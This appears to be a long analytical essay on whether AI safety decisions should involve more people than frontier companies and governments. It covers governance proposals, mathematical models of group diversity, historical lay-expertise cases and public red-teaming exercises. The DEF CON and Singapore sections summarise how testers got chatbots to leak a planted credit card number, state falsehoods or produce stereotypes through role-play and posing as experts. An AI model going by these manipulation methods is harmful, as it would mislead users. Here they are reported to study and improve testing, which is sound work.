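# Wider participation in AI safety, and the dominance of large firms and governments

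## What the dispute is about and who takes part

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people in the field use the term only for preventing catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI. Others include every serious harm, even a hospital transcription tool adding an imaginary treatment to a patient's record. Frontier developers, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples), make most of the important decisions, along with the governments that deal with them. Researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves disagree about whether more people should take part, who they should be, and what they should take part in.

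On 19 November 2024, more than 45 AI experts and practitioners (people who build, deploy or work with AI in a particular setting) met in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The hosts were Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University. A month later, the hosts briefly made the case for wider participation in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024). They concluded that a "pluralistic, collaborative approach to AI safety" was both possible and necessary, and that the participants had brought needed perspectives to "a debate dominated by large corporate and government actors".

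That is really three claims, and they can come apart:

- Wider participation improves the debate, because people with other expertise notice hazards and remedies that a developer's own staff miss. This would be wrong if outsiders mostly repeated what developers already knew.
- Incentives and resources favour the largest firms and the governments that negotiate with them, so that other people have little effect even when they are right.
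- Convenings can counter that advantage.

Someone could accept that outsiders find real hazards and that large firms hold most of the power, and conclude from this that a day of discussion changes nothing. The meeting is decent evidence that such a group can agree on a research agenda, but much weaker evidence that the approach is necessary, since Mozilla did not compare the results with what companies and governments would have produced without it. The hosts also already favored openness. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of the meeting, reports that Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated an open letter in October 2023, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

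### The parties and what each controls

Frontier developers hold the models and decide what each one trains on, which tests it must pass, when it goes on sale and how much of it outsiders may see. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government relationships that a complex certification process would demand, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. Rules that only these three companies could afford to follow would also protect them from competitors, which raises the worry of regulatory capture, where public policy comes to serve the industry it is meant to govern.

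Governments can forbid, delay, fund and buy. In the United States, federal power is large and loosely defined. The advocacy group ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. ARI also counts three states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. Several governments also run AI safety or security institutes, whose technical staff test models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, originally called the AI Safety Institute. These institutes may get access to a model before its public release, but the power to stop a release generally lies elsewhere in government.

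Academic researchers choose their own questions and can publish what they find, but they mostly study models built by others. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, carry out third-party evaluation, which is testing by people who do not work for the model's developer. Some of this is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Evaluators control their methods and their reputation, but they can examine a model only as deeply as the developer's access allows.

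For open-source developers, access is less of a problem. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and anyone with the skill can alter it. The number of generative-model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024, according to figures that François and colleagues cite. Whoever builds a product on an open-weight model controls its safeguards but also has to supply them, whereas most closed models sold through an online interface come with some safety filters built in. Open-source developers and large firms are not clearly separate groups. By November 2024, Meta and the French company Mistral had both released open-weight models, and both had staff at the Columbia Convening.

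Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions and rights groups. These groups can publicise, lobby, sue and ask to take part in decisions. At a G7 meeting in 2026, the heads of AI companies sat next to heads of government and proposed that the two sides share some oversight duties through a common standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the standards are binding.

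The people affected by AI systems are often not their users. François and colleagues mention two kinds of failure: mistranslating an asylum applicant's statement at the border and inventing a treatment for a patient. Neither the applicant nor the patient chose the software. Such people control very little besides what they know from dealing with these systems. Operators need that knowledge to fully understand how an AI system behaves in the world, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025).

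Mozilla's description of the debate is still current. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, who said the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. In late September, the leaders of the frontier companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that a handful of executives and officials were making these choices in private meetings, with no political accountability.

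### Experts, the public, and models trained on many values

In this debate, pluralism means that people with different expertise, interests and values take part. Organisers can pursue it by bringing in more experts and practitioners, chosen for what they know, as the Columbia Convening did. Its list of 51 names includes staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, university researchers, open-source developers, policy groups, an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute and a French government official. Nobody is listed as representing a union, a patients' group or a neighbourhood, so the meeting shows little about participation by the public.

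Public participation rests on a different qualification, which is being affected by a system or simply being a citizen. It is also much more contested. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposed the demand that more people be involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objected that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, has moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand. He would rather make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. These objections do not apply to inviting a nurse to help test a medical model.

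Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, replied to the sceptics by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They grant that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, offers one fairly concrete version. It answers the objection that citizens lack expertise with a division of labour in which residents have power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits without asking residents to set technical parameters. It compares the cost of participation with what cities already spend on consultation about physical infrastructure, and with the cost of a harmful deployment. It is less reassuring about capture, conceding that organised interests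 can take over a participatory body and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion.

Researchers also use "pluralistic" to describe training models to reflect many values. A developer might collect answers that people in one region prefer and fine-tune a model on them, or build a local reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training so that the main model learns to give higher-scoring ones. François and colleagues list such techniques alongside more diverse red teaming, incident reporting and public deliberation on policy, so they are easy to confuse. The difference is who makes the decisions. A company could survey ten thousand people, train a model on their replies, and still decide alone what to test and when to release. François and colleagues also warn that local reward models put an intermediary between the community and the model. *AI of the People, by the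 People, for the People* (2026) extends collective control beyond the data that people supply to the infrastructure, objectives and design choices behind a system.

Participation by experts or the public can be formal or informal. In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, governments, researchers and civil society all have formal roles, such as seats on a body that drafts standards. A convening usually gives its participants no say over anything binding. Critics call either arrangement participation-washing when an organisation consults people for the sake of appearances and the consultation has no effect on the decision.

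### Four reasons to bring more people in

François and colleagues give four reasons for collective input into AI safety, and add that there are others. Each calls for somewhat different participants.

The reason for wider participation most closely tied to safety in the narrow sense is that outsiders may know things developers don't. Information about how an AI system works in practice is scattered among the people around it, and technical documentation may not capture what a community knows about its own circumstances. Outside input, such as incident reports, can reveal edge cases and real-world failures that developers miss. Small groups of similar people also overlook useful ideas as well as hazards. This is a reason to consult practitioners and affected people ahead of general experts, and to do so after a system is in use. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment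 Evaluation*, research on methods for public input has focused almost entirely on the development phase, before most of those people have encountered the system.

Wider participation can also provide a check on conflicts of interest. An institution that profits from releasing a model has reasons to judge it safe, so François and colleagues want several independent layers of review by people with different priorities. Adding more people does not by itself provide this check. An employee of one large developer may be very knowledgeable and still be a poor check on the industry, and so may an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill for access.

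François and colleagues also appeal to the democratic principle that people should have a say over systems that affect them. If they are right, this is a reason for wider participation even when it uncovers no new hazard. But the evidence people offer for the principle often supports a different claim. For example, Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is a preference about outcomes, which an elected government could satisfy by passing a law, without further public involvement.

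Supporters' remaining reason for collective input is that it strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers and keeps knowledge and influence from concentrating in a few companies. François and colleagues illustrate the gap between private and public funding by comparing $67.2 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2023 with a French plan worth €2.5 billion for public AI research. The figures cover different countries and different kinds of spending, so they give only a rough sense of scale. It is also unclear how much consultation would help if the problem is money.

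### The case for leaving decisions to a few parties

Opponents of wider participation argue that a small number of parties would make better decisions about the most capable models, because they have the knowledge, can act fast, can keep dangerous information secret and can be held responsible. Hardly anyone in the debate argues that outsiders have nothing to add.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes much of this case in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay. He proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier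 model would have to pass the body's tests before it could enter the US market. The group making these decisions would be small, but the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

Speed matters because the tests become outdated. Hassabis would revise them perhaps every quarter, and would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger required it, which is presumably easier with five parties than with fifty. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) similarly argues that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. The need for speed is an argument against slow government at least as much as against outside participants, though adding parties does tend to slow the process.

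Secrecy is a separate reason to limit who takes part. A detailed finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous to circulate, and Hassabis wants the standards body to work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Secrecy can also justify excluding the companies. He wants the body to develop tests that developers never see, because a model can otherwise end up fitted to the test.

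How much the argument from knowledge justifies is open to dispute. In an essay on the website of Publix, a German journalism centre, a critic calls it an excuse for letting large firms decide alone because only they supposedly have the know-how, resources and speed to win an arms race against undemocratic rivals. Some of the questions also aren't technical. Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people's freedom to use it as they choose. Experts can help estimate how many bad things will happen and how bad they will be, but their expertise can't settle whether other people ought to accept them. Hassabis concedes something close to this when he writes that the economic and philosophical questions raised by advanced AI should not be left to technologists alone.

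As for responsibility, a court can fine a company and voters can remove a government, but fifty people at a meeting answer to nobody for their advice. This argument depends on someone having the power to hold companies and governments to account, and industry leaders disagree about who that should be. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the first day, Hassabis prefers the industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Altman favours a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Austin points out that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees it. The body that the three companies are planning has no such regulator above it.

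## Why a wider range of participants could find more hazards

If a mixed group finds more hazards than a uniform one, even a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits should want the mixed group. This argument from accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's right to a say. Most of the work on this question comes from statistics, economics and the philosophy of science, and much of it is older than the current debate about AI safety. Some of the results are proved mathematically, but they support a narrower claim than people often take from them.

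### Averaging people's estimates

Suppose three people estimate the number of serious faults in a program, and the true number is 10. They answer 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 12, which is off by 2, a squared error of 4. The individual squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, which average 14.67. The difference, 10.67, is the variance of the three estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their mean.

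This works for any set of numbers. If $n$ people give estimates $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ with mean $c$, and the truth is $\theta$, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The identity holds because each person's error is their difference from the group's mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross terms cancel, because differences from a mean always add up to zero. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is Pythagoras' theorem in another form. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used the disagreement term to help estimate how well committees of neural networks would perform. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applied the identity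 to groups of AI models that make forecasts.

So a group's average is never worse than its average member, and the improvement equals the amount of disagreement. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error. One reason is that the group is being compared with its average member, not its best one. In the example, two of the three people were off by 2, the same as the group, so either of them alone would have done just as well.

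The two terms on the right also move together. If the third person says 25 instead of 16, the variance rises from 10.67 to 52.67, but the group's squared error also rises, from 4 to 25. In Romaniega's example, diversity more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. He argues that the social scientist Scott Page overlooked this in claiming that large diversity implies small error. A group benefits when its members are wrong in different directions, which variance alone doesn't guarantee.

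### Blind spots that reviewers share

A group of reviewers looking for hazards keeps every hazard that any of them lists, rather than averaging their answers. The dangerous hazards are the ones that all of them miss.

Suppose five reviewers each spot half of the hazards in a system. If one reviewer missing a hazard makes it no more likely that another will, the chance that all five miss it is about 3% (one half multiplied by itself five times). But if shared training and incentives hide 40% of the hazards from all five, the group will miss about 40%, even if each reviewer still spots half of all hazards (five-sixths of the visible ones) and so has as good a record as before.

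Comparing lists might even reassure reviewers who share the blind spot. With 100 hazards, two independent reviewers who found 50 each would have about 25 in common. Two reviewers with the shared blind spot who also found 50 each would have about 42 in common, and would naturally conclude that few hazards remain. Ecologists have a standard way to estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches. Here it would give a total of 60 hazards, which includes only those visible to the reviewers and misses the other 40.

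A sixth reviewer from the same background as the first five would find almost nothing new. An outsider who spots only a fifth of all hazards, but is equally likely to spot those the five can see and those they can't, would cut the missed share from 40% to 32%. The outsider would be the more useful addition despite being by far the weakest reviewer of the six. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* similarly ranks AI models by how much worse the best available team becomes when a given model is removed.

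The numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the 40%. The calculation can't show how large the shared blind spot among AI developers' staff is, or whether a particular outsider would notice the hazards in it. An academic who studied under the same professors as the staff probably wouldn't. Measuring how much outsiders find requires tests on real systems.

### Can a diverse group beat the best individuals?

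Including outsiders is easy to justify when they add to a team of strong reviewers, but harder when places are limited and someone has to choose between ability and variety. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire 20. They gave conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random would do better than the 20 top scorers, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

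In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one solution is best. A problem-solver starts from any solution, searches in a fixed way, and stops at another. When one gets stuck, the next takes over from there, and the group stops only when nobody can improve on the current solution. Hong and Page assume that:

- no problem-solver ever stops at a worse solution than the one they started from
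- no single problem-solver always finds the best solution
- at every solution except the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement
- one problem-solver has the highest average performance, with no ties.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the pool's top performers for some group size and some larger pool. The top performers in a large enough pool resemble each other and get stuck in the same places, while the members of a random group mostly get stuck in different places.

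Hong and Page also ran simulations. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle, gave each a random value between 0 and 100, and defined each problem-solver by three numbers, which were the distances it looked ahead for a higher value. These are the average values that the groups reached over 50 trials:

| Groups compared | Best performers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members, looking up to 12 points ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
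| Twenty members, looking up to 12 points ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten members, looking up to 20 points ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In one representative run, the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. Because the range was so narrow, randomly chosen members were nearly as able as the best ones. The result doesn't show that a random group would do well if its members differed greatly in competence.

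The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized nearly every part of this. The theorem as published was false because it allowed ties. A problem-solver could move between two solutions of equal value, which satisfied the diversity assumption without leading to a better solution. Thompson gave a counterexample with four solutions and three problem-solvers, and noted that ruling out ties repairs the theorem.

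Her more damaging objection was that the repaired theorem is trivial. The proof requires unlimited copies of every problem-solver. Thompson illustrates this with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group containing all six, who together always find the best solution. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results almost certainly produces 50 copies of the single best problem-solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. It is unsurprising that a group containing everybody beats 50 copies of one individual. Employers also can't clone applicants, and ten people painting a house wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would. Hong and Page had written in their original paper that the top performers are identical because the theorem is simplified, and that in a more general version they are similar rather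 than identical.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result too, but attributed it to randomness. When she built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than typical random groups.

The replies were more successful on randomness than on triviality. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomisation. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found the flaw in the measure, which compares numbers position by position. It counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both problem-solvers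 look the same distances ahead. Their groups built to cover as many different distances as possible clearly outperformed random ones.

Romaniega goes further than Thompson in arguing that the theorem is trivial. He gives a shorter proof that needs only the best problem-solver and one other who can improve on the best one's failures. He also shows that, under the original assumptions, a large enough random group practically always reaches the right answer unanimously, which does not seem true of any real committee. He then proves a rival theorem in which the more able group does better, by letting members disagree and letting one member of the diverse group make a single mistake. His theorem depends on its assumptions as heavily as the original does, but it shows that small changes to the original assumptions can reverse the result.

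Grim and colleagues' own extension is more informative. In the original simulation, each point's value is unrelated to its neighbours', so doing well on one problem doesn't predict doing well on the next, and the "best performers" are lucky rather than expert. Grim and colleagues smoothed the values so that nearby points resembled each other, and skill began to carry over between problems. Once the randomly set values were more than about four points apart on average, the best performers did slightly better than the random groups. Random groups did better again when problem-solvers could use a much larger range of search distances. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

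The search for hazards in AI probably includes both kinds of problem. Someone who is good at finding security holes in one AI system is likely to be good at finding them in the next, so it makes sense to pick the best people available for that work. Knowledge of how a border agency's translation tool fails for speakers of a particular dialect is unlikely to carry over in the same way. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, but people in AI safety disagree about what counts as a hazard.

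The part of the argument that still holds after the criticism is that a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, which is close to the blind-spot example. This point concerns differences in how people approach a problem, which Hong and Page distinguish from differences in identity. They note that identity may influence how people think, but that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less mutual trust. A panel drawn from ten countries could still share a blind spot if all its members trained in machine learning at similar universities.

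### When another participant makes the group worse

The three estimates in the earlier example averaged 12 when the truth was 10. A fourth person who answers 0 is further from the truth than anyone else, yet brings the average down to 9 and cuts the squared error from 4 to 1. A fourth person who answers 13 is much closer to the truth but pushes the average up to 12.25. Any new answer between −4 and 12 would reduce the group's error, and any answer outside that range would increase it. The newcomer's accuracy matters less than whether their error offsets everyone else's, but people rarely know in advance which way their group is wrong.

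Suppose everyone's errors are independent and centred on zero. Adding a person is then expected to improve a plain average if the variance of that person's errors is less than about twice that of the existing members, and to worsen it if the variance is higher. A group that knows who is unreliable can give them less weight and benefit from almost anybody, but this requires track records, which first-time participants don't have. Engineers who combine several machine-learning models face the same problem. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns that making the models more diverse can raise their average error, so the designer has to find a reasonable trade-off.

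An unreliable participant can't erase the hazards that others have added to a list, but can bury them under bad reports. Suppose a company's staff have time to investigate 100 reports a month. Experienced testers send them 100, of which 60 describe real problems. The company then invites the public, who send another 400, of which 20 describe real problems. The staff now have 80 reports of real problems instead of 60, but if they can't tell good reports from bad ones and pick 100 at random, they will find only about 16 of the 80. Inviting the public therefore helps this company only if somebody also pays for the reports to be sorted.

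How hard it is to sort real hazards from false alarms depends on whether a person who is right can easily show it, which psychologists call demonstrability. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems with low demonstrability, and it cites earlier research that documented free-riding and greater difficulty coordinating in larger groups. A user who has found a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot can usually show it by sending the prompt. A social worker who suspects that a risk score is slowly changing how colleagues treat certain families has nothing comparable to send, so such a report is easily lost among the false alarms even when it's right.

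### How sharing results can hide the right answer

So far the reviewers have worked separately and pooled their results at the end. Zollman (2007) studied what happens when people share results as they go, using a model that two economists had proposed. In a medical version, doctors choose between an old treatment, which they know cures half of patients, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better, then revises that judgment based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

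Suppose the new treatment does badly in early trials by chance. If every doctor hears about it, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody produces any evidence that could change their minds. If each doctor hears from only a couple of others, some will probably miss the bad news and carry on testing, and their later results can persuade the rest. Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but it also takes longer to reach the right answer.

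Medical researchers seem to have neglected a correct idea about stomach ulcers for decades. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) write that the AI field neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's models, for decades. This was partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular research agendas, while industry: concentrated on expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. Both examples benefit from hindsight, and researchers have also been right to abandon many other ideas.

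Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and related models, and found that the benefit of fewer connections disappeared in many cases. They concluded that reducing communication is poor advice for real communities. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports 10,000 simulations for each of several networks, including one based on records of real social contacts. The simulated communities settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all on harder problems in the network where everyone was connected to everyone else. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reviews earlier work in which reducing connections helped especially when the task was complex.

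The effect is real but seems to matter mainly for hard problems, where early evidence can easily mislead. Some AI safety problems are of this kind. Severe failures may be rare, and a few reassuring tests provide little evidence about them, so researchers who share those results quickly could stop looking too soon. For hazards that a tester can reproduce in an afternoon, quick sharing is probably better.

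People also copy each other for reasons unrelated to evidence. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), wanting to fit in could lead agents to stable false beliefs. The paper also describes an earlier model in which the opinions people stated were particularly uninformative when everyone was linked to one central individual. People in that model were more likely to say what they really thought when they were arranged in a ring. If most AI safety researchers hope to work for the same few companies, their field may be more like the network with a single centre.

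Some evidence comes from outside simulations. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes an experiment in which people revised their estimates after seeing other people's. Decentralised groups moved towards the truth, because the most accurate people were the least swayed by others, while centralised groups moved away from it. The paper also describes a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised communities of researchers were much less likely to replicate, because their experiments weren't really independent. This second result is a correlation, but the experiment makes it more believable.

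This result is awkward for supporters of pluralism, because organisers invite people who think differently and then have them talk, which tends to make them think more alike. A meeting that ends in a shared research agenda has lost some of the variety it started with. François and colleagues complain that specialists in online trust and safety and in responsible AI use different terms and risk frameworks, which stops them from sharing tools and insights. That is a real problem, but the separation may also preserve some independence between the two fields.

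Groups can preserve a range of ideas without cutting people off from each other. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group moves towards agreement. The simplest application is to have participants write down the hazards they see before they hear anyone else's. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found in simulations that mixing people with different abilities helps, but that keeping people with similar knowledge together is better in the long run because it preserves differences across the network as a whole. If this holds in real meetings, nurses should perhaps work out what they know among themselves before joining engineers.

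### What farmers and patients knew

In these models, people differ in how they search and in which results they happen to have seen. In practice, outsiders sometimes already have the knowledge experts need, and the difficulty is getting experts to use it.

In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster. Rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills in May 1986, and in June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Ministers said at first that the restrictions would last about three weeks, because scientists had advised them that the caesium would soon become locked in the soil. That was true of the clay soils the scientists had in mind, but in the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills, plants could still take up the caesium, so sheep kept eating it. The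 last restrictions ended in 2012.

The farmers hadn't known about the soil chemistry either, but they knew sheep. To test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to compare results. Farmers told them that sheep used to open hillside would lose condition in a pen and spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway and later abandoned the trial for much the same reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had predicted it. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, though the farmers needed that grass for later in the year.

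The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Officials at first attributed the contamination to Chernobyl, but scientists later accepted that a large share came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' knowledge changed very little while it could still have helped. The main lasting effect was that they stopped trusting the scientists, even on matters the scientists knew more about.

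AIDS activists in the United States had much more success. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how groups such as ACT UP changed the way researchers tested drugs in the late 1980s. Activists knew how patients in trials behaved. People who feared that they were getting a placebo had their pills analysed, shared drugs with other participants, or secretly took other medicines. A trial could therefore look rigorous but produce muddled data. Activists argued that admitting a wider range of patients and allowing them to take other necessary medicines would be kinder and produce more useful results.

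Many researchers were hostile at first. The activists taught themselves virology and statistics until scientists found it hard to dismiss them. They were also lucky that biostatisticians were already arguing about whether trials should resemble ordinary medical practice, and some of them welcomed the activists as allies. Researchers loosened entry rules and relaxed bans on other medicines. From 1989, a scheme called the parallel track gave some patients who couldn't join trials access to experimental drugs. By 1990, activists were taking seats on committees of the main federally funded network for AIDS trials.

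The farmers and the activists contributed specific, practical knowledge from long experience with the sheep or the disease. Neither case shows that a random member of the public would have noticed the same problems. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, and that their case supports widening the definition of an expert more than it supports public participation in general. Both cases are famous because the outsiders were right, so they can't show how often outsiders are right.

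As the activists succeeded, they also lost some of the differences from scientists that had made them useful. The ones who learned to speak like scientists were often educated, white, middle-class men, and they grew more distant from other people with AIDS as they became more technical. Some also changed their minds about the science. By 1994, one group of former ACT UP members was asking regulators for a large trial of the drug saquinavir before approving it, while other activists wanted patients to get it quickly.

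## What outside participants have found in AI systems

Public red-teaming exercises are a fairer test of how often outsiders are right than the famous cases of the farmers and the activists, because the organisers record the reports that graders rejected as well as those they accepted.

### Two public exercises at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to make eight large language models misbehave. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states to take part. Over two and a half days, participants picked from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or invent a law. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading.

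*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' first summary of the data, reports 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 submissions (42%) and had to read and reject about 3,700 others. The three winners had a much higher acceptance rate, with 58 of their 72 submissions accepted (81%). This gap fits the idea that skill at breaking one system carries over to others, though winners will have good records almost by definition.

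The chatbots in the DEF CON 31 red team challenge were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, but it was very easy to make them say false things, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found*. The organisers' final report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use. Participants asked for a story or a role-play, or spoke as if they were experts, and the model agreed with them even when they were wrong. Someone with no bad intentions could do the same by accident and get the answer they hoped for.

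That is useful, but developers probably knew much of it already, because users had been sharing role-play tricks online since soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The organisers had also fixed the 21 topics in advance, which left participants little room to report unexpected kinds of hazard. Participants favoured the topics where success was easiest to recognise. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the one about models behaving worse in languages other than English drew 414.

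The results reveal almost nothing about any particular product, because the organisers didn't label the conversations by vendor. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra filters. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) said that the event had shown external red-teaming could work at scale for AI. The event did show that a crowd can produce thousands of valid failures in a weekend, but nobody there measured whether the companies' own testers had missed those failures.

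The following year's exercise asked more of each participant. Everyone attacked a single open model, OLMo, and had to show that it behaved in ways its documentation ruled out. The organisers had deliberately written documentation that no model could fully meet. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 "flaw reports" in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the new emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction. There were far fewer reports than the year before, but a developer can do more with a report showing how a named model departed from its intended behaviour than with an unlabelled conversation.

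### Tests in languages other than English

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wanted to find hazards that English-speaking testers were likely to miss. In November 2024 it brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to Singapore from nine Asian countries. Most knew little about AI. IMDA ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped organise the 2023 event at DEF CON, and published the results in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

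The participants helped choose the hazards. In workshops beforehand, each country's group ranked the kinds of bias that worried it most, starting from a list based on a benchmark for English speakers in the United States. The Indian group put caste first, which wasn't on the list. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to target young people.

The participants then tested four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION) in English and in their own languages. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and not to use hacking tricks. Participants flagged responses they considered biased, and trained annotators accepted or rejected each one. Annotators accepted 408 of 829 flagged responses (49%) in English and 927 of 1,380 (67%) in the regional languages. A single prompt was enough in 86% of the successful cases. An online round in December, with 308 participants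 from seven countries, added 1,887 accepted responses out of 3,104.

In one of the best examples, a Singaporean asked a model in English for a dialogue between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told it to give them suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which the participant flagged as a set of local racial stereotypes. A tester in California could easily have seen nothing wrong with the dialogue, so translating a test into more languages wouldn't be enough to catch this kind of failure.

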